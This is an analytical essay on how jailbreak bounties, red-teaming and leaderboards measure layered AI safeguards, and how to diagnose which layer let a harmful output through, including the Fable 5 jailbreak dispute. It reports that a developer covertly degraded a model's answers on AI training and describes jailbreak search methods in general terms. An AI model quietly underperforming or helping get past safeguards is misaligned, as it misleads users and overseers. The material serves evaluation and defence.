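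The improved version refused fewer harmless requests, but the difference in results doesn't show that it was weaker, because the tests also differed. The demo had fewer questions, more participants and an automatic grader that told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to find that out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could investigate suspicious users and fix the weaknesses they found.

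For the later systems, Cunningham and colleagues again used eight questions, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that managed this on more than five questions was a high-risk vulnerability, and a universal jailbreak had to manage it on all eight. These are the results for the four designs:

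| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Red-teamers attacked the last system, the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, for an estimated 1,736 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This system has the lowest rate in the table, but a rate based on one discovery is very uncertain. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, and the attempts were independent, the discoveries would still split at least this favourably for it about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through the series, so the rows aren't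 strictly comparable.

Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts against the cascade, nearly three times as many as against the production version, without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The eight-question criterion also excludes some attacks that would worry a biosecurity expert. A jailbreak that extracts seven detailed answers is not universal by this definition, but it would be enough for an attacker who needs only one of those answers.

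### Red-teaming Astra with its safeguards on

OpenAI attacked Astra together with its cyber and biology safeguards by retrying known jailbreaks, varying them systematically, and running automated searches for new ones. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the systematic variations led to a working exploit on the test OpenAI used. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with developing exploits, and OpenAI says it added mitigations for them.

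One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. That includes the computing for Astra's answers but not for the attacking models. The attackers could also see Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't, so the search was a harder test than the hours alone suggest. But OpenAI doesn't report how many jailbreaks it found or how long each one took, so the figure is a measure of effort and gives little evidence of how hard Astra is to break.

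Four private red-teaming firms also tested the safeguards. OpenAI told them which stage of the system had blocked each attempt, so they could work on one obstacle at a time. OpenAI assessed each jailbreak by whether it unlocked something its policies forbid and, if so, how much of the model's ability survived. The firms found no jailbreak that met these criteria. OpenAI does not say in its account of their work how many hours they spent, so the result is hard to weigh. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, so the firms' result is better evidence about the limits of their search than about whether jailbreaks existed.

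SecureBio measured rates instead of searching for a single breakthrough. It used BioTIER, a test with requests that SecureBio thinks a system should refuse and others that it should answer:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's system let through 17.1% of harmful requests, compared with 33.8% for Sol's. But it also turned away 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol's.

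The 82.9% is well below the 0.998 that Astra scored for answering severe biology requests safely with no filters, even though adding safeguards should not make a system comply more often. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different requests and counted different things as failures. SecureBio decided for itself which requests deserved a refusal, while OpenAI graded Astra against its own policy. SecureBio also noted in its assessment of Sol that answers other than refusals vary greatly in risk. The 17.1% is therefore not the share of requests that produced dangerous instructions. But multiplying OpenAI's 0.2% by a classifier's miss rate to estimate the system's failures would have predicted almost none on this test.

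### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Developers choose their own attacks, questions and criteria, so readers can't use these results to rank different companies' products. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to products from four companies. The report comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety.

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that testers can combine in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations roughly at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each combination had to pass two short screening rounds in an area before the team tried it on all 72 requests in that area. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests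 in at least one area.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The difference between the first two models and the last two is far too large to be due to chance. It matters for misuse because someone blocked by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. The previous Anthropic and OpenAI flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test.

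"Universal" means something different here than in Anthropic's bounties. A jailbreak with an independent 75% chance of working on each request would get answers to all eight of Anthropic's questions in a single pass only about 10% of the time (0.75^8 ≈ 0.10). Many of the 63 Grok jailbreaks might therefore not have qualified for Anthropic's prize.

The automated graders undercount successful jailbreaks. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their counts may be too low, but argue that this doesn't change the ranking. Their argument is convincing for Grok and Gemini. The graders' miss rate on the stronger systems is less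 certain, because the checked responses from the earlier Claude and GPT models contained no confirmed jailbreaks.

Even with perfect grading, zero successes in 1,000 random combinations rules out only success rates above about 0.3%. A pool of 100 million combinations could still contain up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make a number that high less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much.

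For each area where random search found nothing, FAR.AI reports with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and tries combinations from its pool at random. An attacker who chose combinations with better judgement could spend much less. The test also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which FAR.AI says can be particularly effective against the strongest systems.

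GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much those exclusions matter, because AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for it before launch. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also mentions a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and contributed to the leaderboard report, so he evidently doesn't take its zero to mean that Sol has no universal jailbreaks.

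Earlier testing may also have made the zeros more likely. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic may have fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI's favourite techniques exposed, and those fixes would help less against a tester who used other techniques.

The leaderboard can't show which layer prevented a harmful answer, because FAR.AI sent requests through each company's API and graded what came back. The model might have refused, or a classifier might have blocked the answer. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but better refusal training could have produced the same zero scores.

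### What "no universal jailbreak found" supports

When a developer reports that testers found no universal jailbreak, it means that people with a given level of skill, access and time did not find an attack that met a given criterion. This can be useful evidence of how much effort an attack would take. If several experts with inside information fail for months, a lone amateur is unlikely to succeed in an afternoon. But the result doesn't give the probability that an attack will work.

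The 3/n limit for zero failures in n runs applies when the runs are independent and come from the population that the claim covers. FAR.AI's random combinations roughly meet these conditions for its own pool, but a search by experts doesn't meet them for any pool, because experts choose attacks they expect to work, learn from each failure and try many variations on one idea. If the idea is hopeless, 1,000 variations on it may provide little more information than the first few. So the 198,000 attempts on Constitutional Classifiers++ don't show that fewer than 3 in 198,000 attacks would succeed.

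An expert's success rate doesn't estimate the general rate either. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The random combinations estimate how common working jailbreaks are in the pool, while the expert's figures are closer to the success rate a skilled attacker would have.

Counting hours instead of attempts avoids some of these problems, but it requires assuming that red-teamers have the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour they work. Under that assumption, finding none in 1,736 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, an average search time below about 580 hours. That is a long time for one attacker, but the more successful participants in Anthropic's demo together spent over 500 hours a day. The bounty result is therefore compatible with a similar group finding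 a universal jailbreak in little more than a day.

The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful. In the demo, all four people who answered every question did so on the sixth or seventh day. We would expect this if attackers improve as they learn how a system reacts. If so, a short test can make a system look stronger than it will be after months of public use.

Universal jailbreaks are also easy to share. The first person may need hundreds of hours to find one, but anyone who receives it can use it at once. For that recipient, p and q rise from 2% and 5% to nearly 100% until the developer fixes the weakness, because the jailbreak works on nearly every request. If only a few people had the jailbreak, the average failure rate over all attempts would barely change. A developer's estimate of joint failure therefore has to come with an estimate of how quickly it can detect a working jailbreak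 and fix the weakness.

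## Finding which layer failed

A developer has to find out which layer let the harmful output through before it can fix the weakness. Retraining the model won't help if someone had switched the classifier off, and lowering a threshold won't help if no classifier covers the content. The investigation has six steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort, and an early answer can make the later steps unnecessary.

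### Three checks before any new test

The investigator first confirms that the output was harmful under the written policy in force at the time. At least two people should judge the saved text separately, because graders make mistakes. FAR.AI's automated graders missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks. The judgment can also depend on who received the text. OpenAI sets stricter limits on sexual content for users it believes are under 18, so a story that would be acceptable in an adult's account could be a failure in a teenager's.

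The second step is to record the product, the model version, the account settings and the layers that were running. The model's name on the screen may not be enough. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it lowered the quality of answers about training frontier language models and said users would not be able to see this. An outsider could have mistaken that restriction for a limit of the model's ability. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the hidden limit after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic said it would instead openly pass such requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An investigator who then recorded only "Fable 5" could blame it for an answer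 that came from Opus 4.8.

The prompt can be misleading too. Anthropic lists "prompt modification" among its measures against the sexual exploitation of children, so the model may receive something different from what the user typed. OpenAI's safety context safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, so someone who repeats the request from a new account won't reproduce the safeguard's effect.

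Third, the investigator checks whether each layer was supposed to cover the content. Some layers may belong to another company. Anthropic monitors use of its API for violations, but it also tells developers who build on the API that they must add their own safeguards against child sexual abuse material. If an app's developer never added those safeguards, the app is missing a layer that Anthropic expected it to have.

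### Rerunning the request and rescoring the exchange

The fourth step is to send the request again with the filters off, keeping the system prompt and conversation history the same. One rerun proves little because models choose their words partly at random. If the model gives the harmful answer to this request 1% of the time, the investigator needs about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it.

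The investigator should also send new requests of the same kind. The original request is a poor guide to the model's overall failure rate, since the investigator learned of it only because it had worked.

Fifth, the developer runs the saved exchange through the classifier offline and compares the score with the one in the production log. Suppose the threshold is 0.8:

| Score in the log | Offline score | Likely explanation |
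|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | The exchange never reached the classifier |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | A different version was running, or it received only part of the text |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | The system ignored the score or acted too late |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | The threshold was too high to catch this output |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The classifier did not recognise the content |

The first three rows are routing or configuration faults, which retraining the classifier would not fix. The last two differ in how many false alarms the developer would have to accept to catch the output. In the example from the start, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 4%. Catching an output that scored 0.75 would therefore raise the rate to somewhere between those figures, while catching one that scored 0.1 could mean blocking a large part of harmless traffic. The developer can make the distinction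 less arbitrary by setting a maximum acceptable false-positive rate in advance. If a lower threshold could have caught the output within that limit, the failure is a threshold choice. Otherwise, it is a classifier miss.

Rescoring works best on a single answer, because the text is fixed, and is less conclusive for agents. If OpenAI's later test of the Hugging Face break-in replayed the agents' recorded actions, it can show which actions the product safeguards would have blocked, but not what the agents would have tried after being blocked.

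### Swapping old and new versions

Harmful outputs sometimes become more common after an update that changed both the model and the classifier. The sixth step is to test each version of the model with each version of the classifier, using the same attacks. These are invented results, in harmful outputs delivered per 100,000 attempts:

| Both old | New model, old classifier | Old model, new classifier | Both new | What caused the rise |
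|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | The new model |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | The new classifier |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 1,500 | Mostly the combination |

In the last row, each update alone doubles the rate. If their effects multiplied, the two together would give 400, so most of the rise to 1,500 comes from the interaction between the new versions. The new model might, for example, phrase harmful answers in a way that only the old classifier recognises. The developer could reverse most of the increase by restoring the old version of either layer.

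The test needs many attempts, because the difference between one delivery in 1,000 and two in 1,000 could easily be chance. It also needs care with activation classifiers, since one fitted to an earlier model may fail on a new model only because nobody has refitted it.

### Seven verdicts

| Verdict | What the investigator finds | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading | The policy allows the text, and whoever called it harmful was wrong | Anyone with the text and the policy |
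| Policy gap | The text is dangerous, but the policy doesn't forbid it | Anyone, if the policy is public |
| Content outside scope | The policy forbids the text, but this layer was never meant to stop it | Outsiders only if the developer publishes the layer's scope |
| Refusal failure | With the filters off, the model writes text it was trained to refuse | The developer, or anyone who has the weights |
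| Classifier miss | The classifier received the whole exchange and gave it a low score | The developer |
| Threshold choice | The score was just under the threshold | The developer |
| Routing or configuration fault | A layer that covers the content didn't run, received the wrong input or didn't act | The developer, from its logs |

More than one layer can fail on the same output. A model may fail to refuse a harmful request and its classifier may also miss the resulting output, in which case both need fixing.

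Outsiders can do the first step and part of the second, but they can usually find only hints about the rest. They can send the same request through a chat app, an API and a cloud platform. If it works on only one of them, the products differ in some way that affects the result, but that difference could be in the system prompt rather than a classifier.

The tests used in the investigation can also be faulty. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original runs.

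### Dividing the blame by probability

An investigator often has to decide where to look before the test results arrive, and an outsider may never get them. Duhem left such decisions to good sense. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling proposed using Bayes' theorem instead, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. He applied it to a historical example with roughly realistic numbers. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, a refutation may have "astonishingly little effect" on a scientist's confidence in the core of a theory. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), he adds that probability theory limits how scientists can rationally change their beliefs, including when they can test several hypotheses only together.

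The same calculation works for a model and a classifier. Suppose the model fails in either 1% of attempts (strong) or 10% (weak), and the classifier misses either 1% of harmful answers (strong) or 10% (weak). The investigator starts out thinking that all four pairs are equally likely. Then someone makes one attempt, and a harmful output gets through. For each pair, with failure rates p and q:

P(pair | delivery) = P(pair) × p × q / (the sum of P(pair) × p × q over all four pairs)

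| Model | Classifier | Chance of a delivery | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.01% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.1% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.1% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Weak | Weak | 1% | 25% | 82.6% |

The rows in which the model is weak add up to 91%, and so do the rows in which the classifier is weak. The harmful output is evidence against each, but it gives no reason to blame one more than the other.

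The developer then makes 100 attempts with the filters off and gets one harmful reply. A strong model has a 37% chance of producing exactly one, while a weak model has about a 0.03% chance. The result is therefore about 1,250 times more probable if the model is strong. This shifts the odds from 10 to 1 that the model is weak to about 125 to 1 that it is strong, a probability of 99%.

The classifier stays at 91%. Clearing the model doesn't shift the blame to the classifier, because the delivery didn't prove that at least one layer was weak. Two strong layers still let through 1 attempt in 10,000, so the explanation could be bad luck. The reruns also provide no evidence about the classifier, because it was switched off.

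The developer has to test the classifier to learn whether it is weak. If it catches all of 50 harmful answers written by this model, the chance that it is weak falls from 91% to about 8%. Getting those 50 answers from a strong model would take about 5,000 attempts with the filters off. After both tests, there is about a 91% chance that both layers are strong and the harmful answer got through by bad luck.

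A harmful output can also be much stronger evidence against one layer than another. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that its model fails in 1% of attempts rather than 2%, and 60% confident that its classifier misses 1% of harmful answers rather than 50%. If one harmful answer reaches a user, the developer's confidence in the model falls only to 82%, but its confidence in the classifier falls to 3%. The classifier's drop is larger because a 50% miss rate would make this outcome 50 times as likely, while a 2% model failure rate would only double its likelihood.

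### What the 91% assumes

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they may not. The 50 answers in the example should therefore come from the same model and from attacks like the one that worked.

It also assumes that the quality of one layer is independent of the quality of the other. This could easily be wrong, since a company with a careless safety team might have both a weak model and a weak classifier. Suppose the investigator starts with a 40% chance that both are strong, a 40% chance that both are weak, and a 10% chance for each mixed pair. One delivery then makes each layer 97% likely to be weak. After the 100 reruns clear the model, the probability that the classifier is weak falls to 72%, because a company with a strong model is more likely to have a strong classifier.

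The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the harmful output came from one ordinary attempt. People usually hear about a harmful output because somebody posted it, and nobody posts the attempts that failed. If they know only that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the chance that the model is weak is 69%. With a million attempts, about 100 harmful outputs would get past even two strong layers, so one screenshot leaves the probability almost unchanged at 50%. A single screenshot from a popular product is therefore very weak evidence of how often harmful outputs occur, although it can refute a claim that they never do.

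The reruns have to be independent and use the kinds of request that the failure rates describe. A real model's failure rate also isn't limited to 1% or 10%. One failure in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the 99% means only that a 1% failure rate is much more likely than a 10% one.

### Objections to the Bayesian answer

Michael Strevens offered a simpler treatment in *A Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He isolated the part of the effect that comes from learning that the theory and the auxiliary assumption aren't both true. If h is the theory and a is the auxiliary assumption:

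P(h | not both true) = P(h)(1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h)P(a | h))

An investigator can use this formula without working out how probable the evidence was under each of the other combinations. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the simplification is much stronger than it looks and leaves out too much of Duhem's problem. The example with four equally likely pairs supports them. If h means that the model is strong and a means that the classifier is, the formula gives each layer a 67% chance of being weak, while the full calculation gives 91%. The results differ because the delivery strongly favours two weak layers over just one and doesn't quite rule out two strong ones, while the formula treats it as if it only ruled out two strong ones.

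Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, makes the more basic objection that the starting probabilities often have no objective meaning, and that if they are only someone's personal opinion, nobody else has a reason to accept the result. He instead compares likelihoods, meaning how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. In his example, a patient takes a tuberculosis test that came from one of two manufacturers. With one kit, a positive result is 498.5 times as probable if the patient has tuberculosis as if they don't, and with the other it is 198 times as probable. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of tuberculosis whichever kit was used, but it is no evidence about which kit that was unless the doctor already has some idea whether the patient is ill. Sober concludes that Duhem and Quine were wrong if they thought a result must always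 bear equally on the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption.

By this method, one harmful output is 10 times more likely to get through with a weak model than with a strong one, whichever classifier surrounds it. The ratio between a weak classifier and a strong one is also 10. These ratios depend on the assumed failure rates and on independence, but not on the investigator's starting opinion. Investigators would do better to report them than the 91%, which also assumes that all four model-classifier pairs were equally likely at the start.

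Starting opinions matter less once test results come in. An investigator who began 90% sure that the model was weak would be 93% sure that it was strong after the delivery and the 100 reruns. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) gives a non-Bayesian answer to Duhem that is consistent with this. It argues that scientists can test auxiliary hypotheses too and let the results guide what they do. A developer can usually do this because it can test its layers separately.

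### Claude Opus 4.6 and sexual content

In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, wrote sexual content that Anthropic prohibits. Anthropic replied that such cases do not show weakness in higher-risk domains, which have their own safeguards. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) describes the safeguards against sexual content in several older Claude models as easy to get around, and says a researcher had alerted Anthropic, apparently without getting a real answer.

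The output seems to break the written policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's usage rules banned pornographic content and "erotic chats", and Begeek reports that the output was explicit and broke Anthropic's published rules. But usage rules cover what customers may do with a model, and don't necessarily match what Anthropic trained the model to refuse. The fault is in Anthropic's choice of refusal policy if it never trained Opus 4.6 to refuse such requests, and in the model's refusals if it did.

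The next step is to find out where the request was sent, because the layers may differ between Claude's website, Anthropic's API and the major cloud platforms. Opus 4.6 was available on all of these at launch (Shrivastava, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 AI model improves reasoning, task handling*). According to Begeek, Anthropic still offered it through the API in August, along with Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, and two of those three models were also on Microsoft's Azure Foundry and Amazon Bedrock. For models on other companies' platforms, Anthropic works with the platform's owner to monitor for violations of its ban on child sexual exploitation.

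It is unclear whether any classifier covered the content. Anthropic's published tests of Constitutional Classifiers concern weapons, and its layered enforcement against child sexual exploitation addresses a much graver harm than explicit writing about adults. If no classifier screened for adult sexual content, every API request already tested the model without a relevant filter, and anyone with access could have repeated that test.

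Most likely, the model failed to refuse and the content was outside the scope of Anthropic's main classifiers. Anthropic could confirm this from its logs and its training policy. If a classifier did cover the content, the developer would have to rescore the saved exchanges to determine whether the cause was a classifier miss, the choice of threshold or a configuration fault.

Begeek also mentions the risk to minors. Anthropic requires organisations to add further safeguards if their products let minors use its models directly. If a teenager received explicit content through such an app, the investigator would have to check the app's own layers as well as Anthropic's.

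Outsiders may still be able to repeat the test. Dubach (2026), in notes updated on 7 November, lists Opus 4.6 as an available legacy model that will be retired no earlier than 5 February 2027. But a refusal now wouldn't show that the August report was wrong, because Anthropic may have changed the safeguards around the model since then.

### Testing Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's reply is right about the classifiers for higher-risk subjects. This case was outside their scope, so it provides no evidence for or against them. There is also evidence that such safeguards existed. Shrivastava reports additional cybersecurity safeguards at launch, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that Anthropic had put in place its ASL-3 protections, the third level in its system of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Neither report measures how well these safeguards work.

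The reply is weaker if Anthropic means that the case has no bearing on higher-risk subjects. The model's refusals are also one of the layers protecting those subjects, and a technique that gets around them for sexual content might also work for a question about a pathogen. But it might not, because a model's refusals can be much stronger in one subject than another, as GPT-5.6 Sol's jailbreak results showed.

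Anthropic could test this by applying the technique that worked on Opus 4.6 to dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests, once with the filters off and once with the full product running. It should also send the same requests without the technique, to see how much difference the technique makes.

| Filters off | Full product | What follows for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Nothing harmful gets through | The technique does not carry over, and the reply is right |
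| The model answers | Nothing harmful gets through | The reply is right about the product, but the classifiers are doing all the work |
| The model answers | Harmful answers get through | The reply is wrong |

The middle result would mean that anyone relying on two layers of protection has only one against this technique. A clean result would also need enough attempts to rule out even a low success rate, since one harmful answer in 100 may be too many when the subject is weapons.

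An outsider could run the half of this test that uses the full product, but would risk a ban and could end up with dangerous instructions. If every attempt failed, the outsider still couldn't tell whether the first or second row applied. Only Anthropic, or a tester it gives access to the model with the filters off, can find out whether Opus 4.6 would have refused without them.

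## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak dispute and the rating of severity

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much a single jailbreak proves, and users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Anthropic accepted that someone had got past one of its safeguards, but denied that this made the product dangerous. The dispute led Anthropic, and later the Frontier Model Forum, to propose scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

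### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The export control barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to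 the public again the next day.

The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public went without Fable 5 for about 19. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the duration down to two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* rounds it up to roughly three.

### What each side took the jailbreak to show

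Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and no exploit code. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making Amazon's findings look minor.

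Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave nobody a new capability. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Before launch, its staff and testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that lesser jailbreaks would exist. It said that governments recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

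The government said much less in public. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials described their evidence only verbally. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote when the controls ended that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement doesn't show whether officials had come to agree that the jailbreak was minor. They could have lifted the controls because Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, or because it had agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web reports. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, consider both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

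The published facts also offer some support for the suspension. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, only the safeguards keep the public from Mythos 5's hacking ability, which Anthropic says exceeds that of all but the most skilled human experts. Within three days of the release, the government knew of a way past one of those safeguards. The output Amazon's researchers got may matter less than what the same method could get from a harder target.

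Anthropic's comparison with weaker models can't settle that point. If the researchers tried the method only on software with easy vulnerabilities, weaker models would match Fable 5 even if the method had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do. A better test would apply the method to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but neither of its two posts describes such a test.

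### Four categories of request and a safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests that its classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
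| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, security training | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders. Many security professionals do high-risk work as part of their jobs, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The distinctions can be fine. For example, debugging malware is prohibited but taking it apart to learn how it works is benign, so a classifier that recognised only the subject would misclassify one of them.

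Requests to find vulnerabilities are especially hard to classify because their risk category depends on what other companies' models can do. A request can move from high risk to low risk when a competitor releases a better model. A user who asks a model to check code also doesn't know what flaws the code contains, and the request looks the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find.

Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic knowingly uses its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In effect, only clearly safe requests get through. The margin overlaps considerably with the low-risk category. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting more false positives.

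### Which claim fails when a request gets through

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to find a vulnerability that any ordinary scanner can detect, and it does. The request falls inside the margin, but it wasn't harmful, so the output doesn't disprove the claim that the classifiers stop harmful requests. It would disprove a claim that they block everything in the margin, but Anthropic doesn't claim that. The model hasn't failed either, unless Anthropic trained it to refuse such requests.

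If a user asks for ransomware and receives it, the classifiers have missed something that Anthropic intends them to block every time. The model has probably failed too, since Anthropic also trains it to decline dangerous requests. A single case would not refute Anthropic's broad claim about the whole product, which is only that the safeguards "greatly reduce the likelihood" of misuse. However, Anthropic also says that Fable 5 provides none of Mythos 5's unique offensive capabilities, and a jailbreak that elicited one of them would refute that.

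For high-risk requests, the classifiers may be the only layer that failed, as with the dual-use help that OpenAI's misuse monitor restricts. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to security professionals, so it probably hasn't trained the underlying model to refuse all such requests.

Anthropic describes what Amazon's researchers obtained as a borderline case inside the margin. That description fits the vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find, but it fits the exploit code less well. Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that list, which Anthropic published after the event, the classifiers missed something they should have blocked. The miss is less dangerous because Haiku 4.5 could write the same code.

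A jailbreak that gets a harmless request past the classifier may also work on prohibited ones. Suppose the classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.2, and that a harmless request in the margin normally scores 0.4 and a prohibited one 0.95. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.25, the harmless request falls to 0.15 and gets through, but the prohibited one falls only to 0.70 and is still blocked, as the margin is meant to ensure. Another jailbreak might make every cyber request score 0.1, like ordinary programming, and both would get through. Because the harmless request gets through in either case, the developer should repeat the test with prohibited requests to tell the two jailbreaks apart.

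### The fix and its cost

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. This claim covers one technique and is little evidence about others. Someone who kept trying that technique might still get through eventually. But Anthropic would have a chance to notice the repeated attempts, because it monitors use and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

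The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the trade was worth it.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so a user could get much the same help as before unless its own safeguards block the request. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't. But if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the fix could prevent very little harm.

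### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute showed that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

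Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if only an expert could pick out the useful answers from many bad ones.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
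- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
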